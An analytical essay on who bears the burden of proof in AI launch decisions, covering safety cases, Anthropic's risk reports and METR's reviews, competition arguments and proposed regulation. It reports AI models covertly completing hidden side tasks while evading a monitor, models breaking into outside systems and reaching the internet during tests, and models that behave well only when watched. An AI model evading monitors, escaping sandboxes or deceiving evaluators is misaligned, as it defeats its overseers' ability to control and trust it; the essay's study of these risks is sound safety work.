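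Thresholds can also direct effort to the wrong place. The ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, and Karnofsky worries that it neglected ordinary security as a result. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard meant that sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic revised the policy to exclude such employees. It reasoned that few of its staff could carry out such a theft, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filter. That may well be right, but Anthropic was still deciding what the standard required when it had to meet it.

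How much a threshold helps worried staff depends on what the firm has promised to do when the evidence is unclear. Suppose Heron's developer has promised to add a filter unless it can rule out an improvement of more than 10 percentage points. The tester can then cite the inconclusive trial, and the launch team has to add the filter or run a larger trial. If the developer has promised a filter only once it determines that Heron has crossed the threshold, the same trial gives her almost nothing to cite.

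## Can a structured safety argument stand in for a probability?

If a firm has promised to add safeguards unless it can show that a model is below a threshold, its launch team has to show this without a credible estimate of the probability of harm. Other dangerous industries use a safety case for this purpose, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

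The method spread in Britain after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that offshore operators submit safety cases to a regulator, and the law soon required them to. The operator bears the burden of proof, because an unconvinced regulator can reject the case without proving that the platform is dangerous. AI firms have borrowed the method but mostly judge their own arguments. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve, are among the most detailed public examples.

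### A small safety case for Heron

A safety case starts with a top claim that is specific enough to be proven wrong, and "Heron is safe" is too vague. The developer could instead claim that for the next six months, even without its filter, Heron can't give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The developer could define serious help as raising the novice's chance of completing the difficult laboratory work by more than 10 percentage points.

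The developer then divides the top claim into subclaims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. It also states what it assumes without proof, which here is that the attackers are novices without expert help and that nobody steals the model's weights.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Where it could break |
|---|---|---|
| The harmless procedure in the trial is a fair stand-in for the real work | Virologists compared the two | Heron may help most with a step that the trial left out |
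| Heron raises novices' success on that procedure by no more than 10 points | 12 of 30 succeeded with Heron, 8 of 30 without it | The trial can't exclude an improvement of up to 37 points |
| The trial showed Heron at its best | Testers used a version that doesn't refuse, and taught the novices to prompt it | Heron may have suspected a test and held back, or criminals may prompt it better |
| Heron won't become much more useful within six months | Customers can't retrain it | Someone may connect it to a new tool that makes up for its weaknesses |

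The case fails at the second subclaim. The developer could repair the case with a trial of 150 novices in each group, if that trial found little or no improvement. Or the developer could give up on showing that Heron itself is harmless and argue that the filter will stop novices from getting help, which would take different evidence.

The table also shows that Heron's 80 correct answers out of 100 don't support any of the four subclaims. People in a meeting can argue about that score for an hour without noticing this.

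The assumptions can fail too. A safety case that relies on a filter assumes that the filter is on, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large exception at a firm whose argument about biological weapons depends heavily on such filters.

### Arguing that a model isn't capable enough

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being able to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Heron's case is an inability argument.

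Inability is the simplest of these to argue, because the developer only has to be confident that the model isn't hiding its abilities and can otherwise ignore its intentions. The developer picks a task that anyone causing the harm would have to complete, preferably in an easier version, and tries hard to get the model to succeed, giving it good tools and a skilled user. If the model still fails, it very probably can't do the real task, which is harder. A success is much less informative because the real task may still be too hard, so these tests can clear weak models but can't settle whether more capable ones could cause the harm.

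Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again couldn't rule out that the model could give serious help with known chemical and biological weapons, so the company relied on safeguards. The two are versions of one model, released on September 1, 2026.

For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic still argued that its model was not capable enough to pose the risk. The threshold was whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists. Experts in biological and chemical defence tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third chemist gave it 0. None of the experts has yet given any model a 4.

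In another, less reassuring exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists with the model had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario.

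Anthropic nevertheless concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model was below the threshold, though it still restricted the model's help with sensitive biology. The model rarely had new ideas, went along with weak plans, misrepresented some published findings and gave guesses as firm figures. These are sensible reasons, but they don't prove the conclusion. Someone had to weigh the experts' ratings and the model's flaws against the crop exercise, and another reader could weigh them differently.

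### Four claims at 95% each

Suppose a larger trial repairs Heron's case and the developer is now 95% confident in each of its four subclaims. The top claim requires all four to be true. If they are independent, the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the developer would need about 98.7% confidence in each subclaim. With ten independent subclaims at 95% each, the chance that all are true falls to about 60%.

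The remaining 19% is the chance that the argument has at least one false step, not the probability that Heron is dangerous or that an attack will happen. Even if a step is false, Heron could still be harmless for a reason nobody wrote down, but a firm that has accepted the burden of proof can't count on that.

If the four subclaims never fail together, the chance that all of them hold is 80%, which is lower than if they were independent. If they always fail together, it is 95%. Dependence is a bigger problem when a developer offers several arguments for the same claim and needs only one of them to be right. Two independent arguments that each have a 20% chance of failing will both fail only 4% of the time. If both depend on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, they will fail together at least 10% of the time, however strong each looks on its own.

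The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is weakened because many of its eight main claims depend on the first, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that the company acknowledges this. Anthropic does point out that several converging arguments support each of two other claims, that dangerous hidden misalignment is very unlikely if it would show up across many situations, and that the expected harm is low if it would show up only in a few.

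The evidence for that first claim soon got weaker. In one test, a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15% of the time in both conditions, against an older, weaker monitor. Anthropic decided that its claim was not significantly weaker, because its monitoring had improved as the models got better at evading it. That is a reasonable defence of the overall system, but the claim was about what the models can do, and it now depends partly on the monitor staying ahead of them.

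A structured argument can even look like a probability calculation without containing any numbers. In the August report, Anthropic broke the risk from each kind of misalignment into three factors:

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The formula is correct by definition, as thezvi observes, but he doesn't see how anyone could measure its factors. Writing it out doesn't supply the missing figures, and Anthropic describes the factors in words such as "low" and "somewhat likely". Errors in the factors would multiply, as in Murray and colleagues' models of cyberattacks.

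### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up over the previous few years.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that a competent safety case would have caught the danger. The people who produced the actual safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

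Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the method encourages such failures. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away the rest. This confirmation bias affects honest engineers too. Leveson wants safety engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

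Her objection complicates the case for giving the launch team the burden of proof. A team told to prove that its model is safe has an incentive to stop looking for problems once its argument is good enough to pass. Giving that team the burden helps only if someone else is trying to find flaws in the argument.

AI safety cases can have the same bias in their list of dangers. In its August argument, Anthropic covers eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as copying itself to outside computers or poisoning the training data of later models, and explains why each is unlikely or manageable. It then claims that these eight are enough. thezvi replies that handling eight listed dangers is good evidence about unlisted ones only if the firm prepared its defences without those eight in mind, much as a teacher tests students on problems they haven't practised.

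Defenders of safety cases mainly reply that somebody independent should attack the argument and that the strongest counter-arguments should be written down beside it. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases", rather than abolishing them, to change how their writers think. Clymer and colleagues propose that reviewers write a separate risk case arguing that the system is dangerous, so that the decision resembles a trial with two sides. The dissenting report in OpenAI's guidelines for training runs would serve much the same purpose.

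*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to a later catastrophe. Anthropic tried independent challenge by publishing the report in October 2025 with two reviews, one by two of its own researchers and one by METR.

Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, shows how much a clear structure helps a critic. It made four main claims, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) graded each one. METR agreed that Anthropic had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in the model, and that the model's limits made ambitious harm very difficult. It mostly agreed that such goals were unlikely to arise from the firm's training. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that the model would be unable to hide such goals, partly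 because Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how the model behaves when it suspects a test. It also objected that Anthropic never said, even roughly, what kind or frequency of bad behaviour would count against its conclusion. A reader who saw only the overall rating, "very low but not negligible", could not have told where METR disagreed.

The Nimrod case shows that an independent adviser is useful only if the adviser does the work. Anthropic had an instance of its own model, Mythos 5, check the draft of the August 2026 report for omissions and misrepresentations. Because Anthropic trained it, Mythos 5 is not an independent reviewer of whether Anthropic's models are trustworthy. It had access to internal messages, documents and code, and The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and began by disclosing the model's conflict of interest. The review did raise at least one real concern,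 about training a model in ways that make its later test results less trustworthy.

### Sixteen people and one question

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its new policy, covered four kinds of catastrophe. One was that AI would automate research so quickly that it upset the balance of power between countries, or that people lost control of the AI. Anthropic had no consensus on how likely this was, so it used an inability argument. It treated the automation of AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and rated the risk from its models as "very low" because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research.

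Anthropic's usual tests no longer supported that argument well. Opus 4.6 got nearly everything right on most of the tasks in one set of research tasks. For another set, Anthropic had decided beforehand that a score below 0.6 would rule out a model being equivalent to an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met this threshold. Staff found that it couldn't manage itself through a vague, week-long task and didn't know the company well enough to set priorities.

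METR saw the survey questions. According to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 respondents could have put the chance at 40% and still given that answer, so their unanimity doesn't show that the chance was "very low".

The survey's wording also favoured a reassuring answer. It opened with a statement that Anthropic would use it as a main input in ruling ASL-4 in or out, and the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered both these problems and the small sample minor. Even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample of staff, a result of zero would be consistent with about 17% of all staff thinking the opposite.

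Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them by direct message and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four then gave the lowest answer. The fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

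### Why asking only the worried biases the result

Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more danger, which is a problem even though asking people to explain a surprising answer is reasonable. Anthropic had disclosed in the model's system card that five staff first answered differently. METR had no reason to think that the messages put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries.

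Suppose two of the five misread the question and really thought replacement unlikely. Suppose also that two of the other eleven misread it in the opposite direction, perhaps by imagining a much harder threshold, and really thought replacement likely. The true count of worried staff is still five. The firm will find all five if it asks everyone again, but only three if it asks just the original five. Following up only with staff who first reported being worried can lower the count but never raise it, even if everyone answers honestly and without pressure.

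Anthropic's argument was supposed to put the burden of proof on the company, but this procedure, which produced its main piece of evidence, put the burden on the worried staff. Employees had to defend an answer of "likely" to a colleague, but didn't have to give a reason for answering "unlikely". The fifth employee's inconclusive answer was even counted as agreement that the model was below the threshold.

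Anthropic could easily have avoided this by following up with all 16, or with an equal number chosen at random from each side. It could also have had someone with no stake in the launch ask the questions. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either adding an option below 1% or letting respondents give their own percentage.

Even with better questions, the survey would have relied on people's judgment of how much AI helps them, which is poor. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The survey may therefore have been wrong in either direction, since a similar overestimate by Anthropic's staff would have made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous than it was.

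### A true conclusion without enough evidence

METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

It also found a gap in the argument's structure. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI might speed up progress dramatically before then, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Even a perfect survey showing that the model couldn't replace researchers would not have ruled this out.

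METR was persuaded by its own tests and by months of people using Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science. In its review of the sabotage report, METR had also become more confident because several weeks of public use had passed without a major incident.

This evidence helps an outsider judge whether the conclusion is true, but it couldn't have informed the decision to release Opus 4.6, because it came from the release. Under a default-hold norm that required Anthropic to show very low risk from its report alone, the report should have failed, even though its conclusion was probably right. Courts sometimes acquit guilty people in the same way, because the prosecution hasn't met its burden of proof.

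Months without an incident suggest that a model cannot automate a whole field of research, because if it could, some of its many users would probably notice and say so. This argument resembles the Nimrod engineers' belief that their aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, but it is stronger. A rare fault that appears only under unusual conditions, such as a fuel leak near a hot pipe or a model that misbehaves only when it detects a chance to escape, can go unnoticed for much longer.

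The review led to at least one improvement, since METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the fifth employee. But METR finished on April 27, when the model had already been in public use for weeks, so its findings could not delay the release. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review, but it didn't, and it made no redactions.

Anthropic's later arguments have been somewhat easier to test. In September, Anthropic wrote that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85% on an internal test called CoBench. The test places a model in a past state of the company's systems, where it must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. thezvi reports that Anthropic's best internal model scored 62.8% in August. The 85% mark is a prediction that could turn out wrong, and in February METR had found too few predictions of this kind. But Anthropic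 had concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold even though it passed the 0.6 mark on the earlier test. The new mark will mean more if the company keeps to it after a model passes 85%.

Staff impressions were the most important factor in the September decision. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5.1 extensively, and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones.

### What does "very low" commit a firm to?

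Anthropic ends each of these arguments with a short phrase that serves as a probability. The table shows the phrases it has used for the level of catastrophic risk from misaligned models, which some of the documents describe as sabotage.

| Date | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Bowman and colleagues assessed the models in use that summer |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic assessed mainly Opus 4.6 |
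| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | "Low" in the summary, later corrected to "very low" | Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| August and September 2026 | Low | Anthropic cited increased uncertainty |

The change in August followed two reports of security incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on July 30 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing. All the models involved were running without their usual safeguards against hacking.

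According to the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic believed its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" but raised the rating because it was less sure of them. Doubt counted against the firm, whereas at NASA in 1986 inconclusive data had counted in favour of the launch.

Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating but doubts that the arguments were as strong as Anthropic thought. Several of them assume that the company would notice if its models misbehaved. But he points out that models in its tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic discovered this only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to look back through its records. If so, the incidents were direct evidence against that assumption, as well as a reason for general caution.

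The effect of the new word is much harder to see. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. It didn't plan to release Model 2, its strongest internal model, but told Axios that it routinely trains models it doesn't intend to release. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1 with the "low" rating. Anthropic investigated the incidents and worked on its security, but it would presumably have done so whatever it called the risk.

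Anthropic doesn't appear to have defined these words as ranges of probability, or to have said what it must do when it replaces one with another. In February, it did say that if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, its Risk Reports would "need to be made more comprehensive". In June, Anthropic listed the correction from "low" to "very low" among small fixes such as the repair of a broken link, which suggests that little depended on the choice of word.

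People who agree on a phrase may still disagree about the risk. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent later asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

The difference can change a decision. Heron's $3 million filter, for example, is worth buying if the chance of an accident is above 0.06%. One member of the safety team might take "very low" to mean 0.1% and another 0.01%, in which case only the first would think the filter worth buying. They could both sign the same safety case and not discover the disagreement until someone asked them to approve the purchase.

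Heron's developer could make its ratings more useful without knowing the exact probability. It could define "very low" as a chance its reviewers are confident is below 0.06%, and "low" as a chance from 0.06% to 3%, the point at which a three-month wait becomes worthwhile. It could then promise in advance to buy the filter unless the reviewers agree on "very low", and to wait if they can't agree that the risk is at most "low". The reviewers would still disagree about the evidence, but the launch team would know what it had to show, and a change from "very low" to "low" would oblige the firm to buy the filter.

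## Does competition shift the burden back onto those who want to wait?

If the people who want to launch Heron can't show that the risk is low enough, they can still argue that a rival will soon release a similar model whatever Heron's developer does. On this view, the firm would lose its position by waiting, and nobody would be safer. If the firm accepts this, worried staff who point to a danger also have to show that a delay would reduce it.

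Anthropic uses a general version of this argument to explain why it no longer commits to the strictest safeguards on its own. The full argument has four steps:

1. Other developers will go ahead even if a careful firm pauses.
2. The careful firm will lose influence, including its ability to do safety research on the best models.
3. Its pause may therefore leave the world less safe.
4. So the people who want a pause must show that it would help.

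Anthropic doesn't assert the fourth step, but a firm that accepts the other three can easily come to assume it. The firm chooses who has to answer the empirical questions of what rivals would do if it paused, how much influence it would lose and whether the world would be safer. In July 2026, Anthropic conceded that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so the evidence comes from smaller episodes.

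### Will rivals go ahead anyway?

When an AI firm loses business over its limits on use, a competitor sometimes steps in within hours. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the firm a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its terms left broad room for military use.

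This shows that a customer can quickly switch to another firm's existing model. It is weaker evidence about a pause in development, because a rival still has to build the next model, and its speed depends partly on the careful firm. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists several ways the company speeds up other developers. Some train their own models on Claude's answers without permission, and some use Claude in their development work. Anthropic's research ideas also spread, and its success attracts investment to the whole field. thezvi adds that firms push harder when they are behind. If Anthropic paused, rivals might continue, but more slowly.

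### Does a firm lose influence by pausing?

Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to slow down unsettled some of their customers. But the pledges also made more people outside Silicon Valley and Washington aware of AI's possible dangers. After Anthropic lost the Defense Department's business over its refusal, its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts.

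The length of the pause probably matters most. A firm that stopped for two years would almost certainly fall far behind, while one that delayed a launch by two weeks might lose very little. The competition argument is therefore much stronger against the years-long pause that Anthropic feared its old policy would require than against the extra trial that Heron's tester wants.

### Would the world be less safe?

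Losing influence makes the world less safe only if the firm's influence does more good than its models do harm. Anthropic argued in August that its continued development passes this test, citing its limited release of Mythos Preview, its support for some state safety laws and its openness about risks. thezvi sees some merit in this argument, but notes that Anthropic "cannot be objective" about it and is also the firm advancing the frontier.

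A pause might also change what others do. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have credibly signaled that it took the risks seriously, and might have led to action on the competition problem. Karnofsky expected people to dismiss it as a false alarm. No leading firm has stopped all its development, so nobody can settle this from experience.

A pause may leave the world safer or less safe. That uncertainty doesn't put the burden of proof on either side, so it favours launching only if launching was already the firm's default.

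The argument also makes the job of worried staff much harder. Heron's tester understands laboratory trials, but she would now have to predict how rivals, customers and governments will behave. The launch team has the sales figures and follows the competition, so it is better able to show what a three-month delay would cost.

### How five firms can each count their risk as zero

Firms often make the competition argument in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk their own models add. Suppose five firms could each release the same capability, the first release would create a 10% chance of disaster, and later releases would add no risk. Each firm assumes the other four will release, so it counts its own contribution as zero because the risk would be 10% either way. All five then release the capability, and none takes responsibility for the 10% risk.

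Each of the five firms correctly calculates that pausing alone achieves nothing if the other four release anyway. But a pause by all five would remove the whole danger, and the calculation leaves out that possibility because it assumes the other four will release. The assumption also helps to make itself true, because each firm that acts on it releases, as the others expected.

A firm can reach nearly the same result without being sure what its rivals will do. If it thinks each of the other four has an independent 50% chance of going ahead, the chance that all four hold back is only 1 in 16, so it would put its own contribution at about 0.6 percentage points.

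Even when every release adds some risk, firms that count only what their own release adds will miss part of the total. If each of the five releases brings its own independent 10% chance of disaster, the total chance is about 41%. Each firm, taking the other releases as given, adds about 6.6 percentage points. These contributions sum to about 33 points, leaving about 8 that no firm counts.

If one firm goes first and its rivals would have followed six months later, it has taken away six months that other people could have spent preparing for the danger. The excuse that the danger already exists is therefore weakest for the leading firms.

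Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that accounts for risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the example, no single firm can avoid the risk from the other four, but the five together could. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total. If all five firms did this, each would have to publish the 10%. That wouldn't prevent the disaster, but it would show governments how much risk a joint pause could avoid.

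### What the written rules require

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so a forecast isn't enough. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, with information to support that claim.

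These conditions put the burden of proof on the people who want weaker safeguards. But the condition about overall risk has the same flaw as other marginal reasoning. In the five-firm example, the second firm to release would meet it easily, because its release adds nothing to the overall risk. Staying more protective than the rival is also easy if the rival has almost no protection.

Competition can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI doesn't require rigorous confirmation or a public announcement in this case, and it doesn't explain how much a rival's release should count.

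Anthropic's commitments concern delay rather than weaker safeguards, and apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until it at least matches their protection. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

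Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting point. It used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind. A hold is also easier to end than to start. Anthropic needs clear evidence of a lead to begin one, but can end it once it "no longer" believes its lead is significant.

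Anthropic has a separate rule for cases where it considers the industry's absolute risk high but goes ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk. It must then publish what it knows about rivals' models and safeguards, how this affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get a vote only if marginal risk plays a "major" role. Anthropic doesn't define "major", so the Responsible Scaling Officer may have to decide whether they vote.

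| Rule | Who must supply evidence | What they must show | If a rival's position is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Those who want lower safeguards | A rival already has a dangerous model without comparable protection | The safeguards stay |
| Anthropic must delay if it has a clear lead | Those who want to delay | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | No duty to delay |
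| Anthropic must delay to match careful rivals | Those who want to delay | Every relevant competitor can make a strong safety argument | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic may proceed on marginal risk | Those who want to proceed | The comparison with rivals and the benefits justify going ahead | The board and trust judge an incomplete comparison if it plays a major role |

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments to delay apply, and that it will have to use its "best judgment". A single secretive competitor could be enough to free it from those commitments, though it could still choose to pause.

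Suppose Heron is highly capable and its developer hears a rumour that a rival is about to release a similar model without a filter. Under OpenAI's clause, a rumour is not enough evidence, so Heron's safeguards stay as they are. Under Anthropic's rule for a firm in the lead, the same rumour may be enough to put that lead in doubt, in which case the developer no longer has to delay.

### OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic said it need not

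OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to take opposite positions in August 2026. OpenAI announced on August 7 that it was pausing some work on Astra, and on August 18 that it had also paused some training. Between those dates, Anthropic published its Risk Report and, according to Axios, said it wouldn't have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report.

Neither firm based its public case on competition. OpenAI wrote that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead" of the growing risks, and it accepted delays without asking rivals to do the same. Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a similar pause. It therefore had to provide evidence that its own models were under control.

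Other people did see a race. An AI analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that if everyone else slowed down, Anthropic would most likely be the first to reach artificial general intelligence. Someone at OpenAI who opposed the pause could have cited Anthropic's statement as proof that rivals would carry on.

On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its work after its models broke into outside systems. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had stopped the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job.

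Anthropic had resumed most of the training by the time it disclosed the pause. The pause probably overlapped with its statement that it did not need to stop. The pause and the statement are compatible if the statement meant a general halt, but in mid-August outsiders could reasonably have believed that Anthropic was carrying on as normal when it wasn't.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much influence by slowing down either. It released Astra on September 3. *Astra两周抢走13%份额，Anthropic或提前发新模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many firms' models. About two weeks after its launch, Astra had roughly 13% of business spending on AI there, against 8% for Anthropic's Fable models. Counting only the two firms' models, OpenAI's share of usage reached about 65% in the first week of September, its first lead over Anthropic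 in two and a half years. The figures cover only one platform, and the pause was short and partial, so they can't show how much influence a firm would lose in a long one.

What happened next is better evidence of a race. On September 12, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown. A week later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three sources who said the firm was considering releasing a new model to counter Astra's momentum. Both firms had paused earlier, but OpenAI's launch apparently gave Anthropic a reason to launch.

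Both firms have since slowed down again, though they acknowledge that doing so puts them at a competitive disadvantage. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one got around security safeguards and reached the internet. By November 30, Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve later models.

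Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. With reliable verification, OpenAI could have known in mid-August that Anthropic had also paused some of its training.

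## Should developers have to prove safety, and does any law make them?

The pauses of 2026 were voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when they had enough evidence to resume. A government could instead require every developer to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it. That would weaken the competition argument, at least among firms under the same law, because a careful firm would no longer have to wait alone.

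### Why the developer might bear the burden

The developer has most of the evidence, including the training records, the test results and staff who have used the model for months, while an outsider may have only the finished product. Requiring the outsider to prove that the model is dangerous also gives the developer a reason not to look for problems, because a test it never runs can't produce evidence against it. A missing test would count against the release if the developer had to prove safety instead.

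Since the developer earns the money from a release and outsiders bear much of the risk, it also seems fairer to ask the developer to justify the risk than outsiders to prove it is too high.

Since 1938, American drug makers have had to show that their products are safe. Congress passed this requirement because more than 100 people had died the year before from a liquid medicine whose manufacturer had used a poisonous solvent without testing it for toxicity. No federal law had required such a test.

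*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes a similar rule for advanced AI. A regulator would set a limit for each major risk, and developers would have to give positive evidence that they were staying below it. A lack of evidence of danger wouldn't be enough. The proposal is modeled partly on nuclear power, where American reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

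The evidence could concern how a model behaves, what happens inside it, or how the developer trained it. In one possible test, a developer would receive 100 models, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when their inputs suggest they are being watched. All of them would behave identically during the test, so the developer would have to identify the deceptive ones from their internal workings. Passing would show that the developer has tools that could detect this kind of deception, but not that its own model is free of it. Wasil and colleagues would also ask for evidence of good security, a strong safety culture and emergency plans.

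The numerical limits are the weakest part of the proposal. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. Nuclear engineers can estimate the likelihood of rare accidents from records of how often pumps and valves fail, and can roughly check those estimates against experience. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors suffered core damage once in 10,000 years, there would be one such accident about every 23 years. AI developers have no comparable records. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, which they cannot run for catastrophes.

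### Would such a rule ban everything?

Taken literally, a duty to prove that a model is safe would ban the development of powerful AI models, because nobody knows how to prove that any of them is safe.

A regulator who didn't want to do that would probably accept a substitute. Developers might submit thousands of pages that only a large company with a compliance department could produce. Or they might prove something narrow, for example that a model never uses racial slurs. Either could satisfy the regulator without making a catastrophe less likely.

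The rule also depends on people knowing what good evidence would look like. An aircraft maker can show that a wing is strong enough because engineers broadly agree on how to test wings, but AI researchers have no such agreement about testing models for safety. Setting a standard too early could make things worse. If the law defined safety as passing a set of behavioural tests, an unsafe model might pass by recognising the tests, and its developer would have no legal reason to study how training had shaped the model's goals. That research could matter because it may be easier to avoid training a deceptive model than to detect one afterwards.

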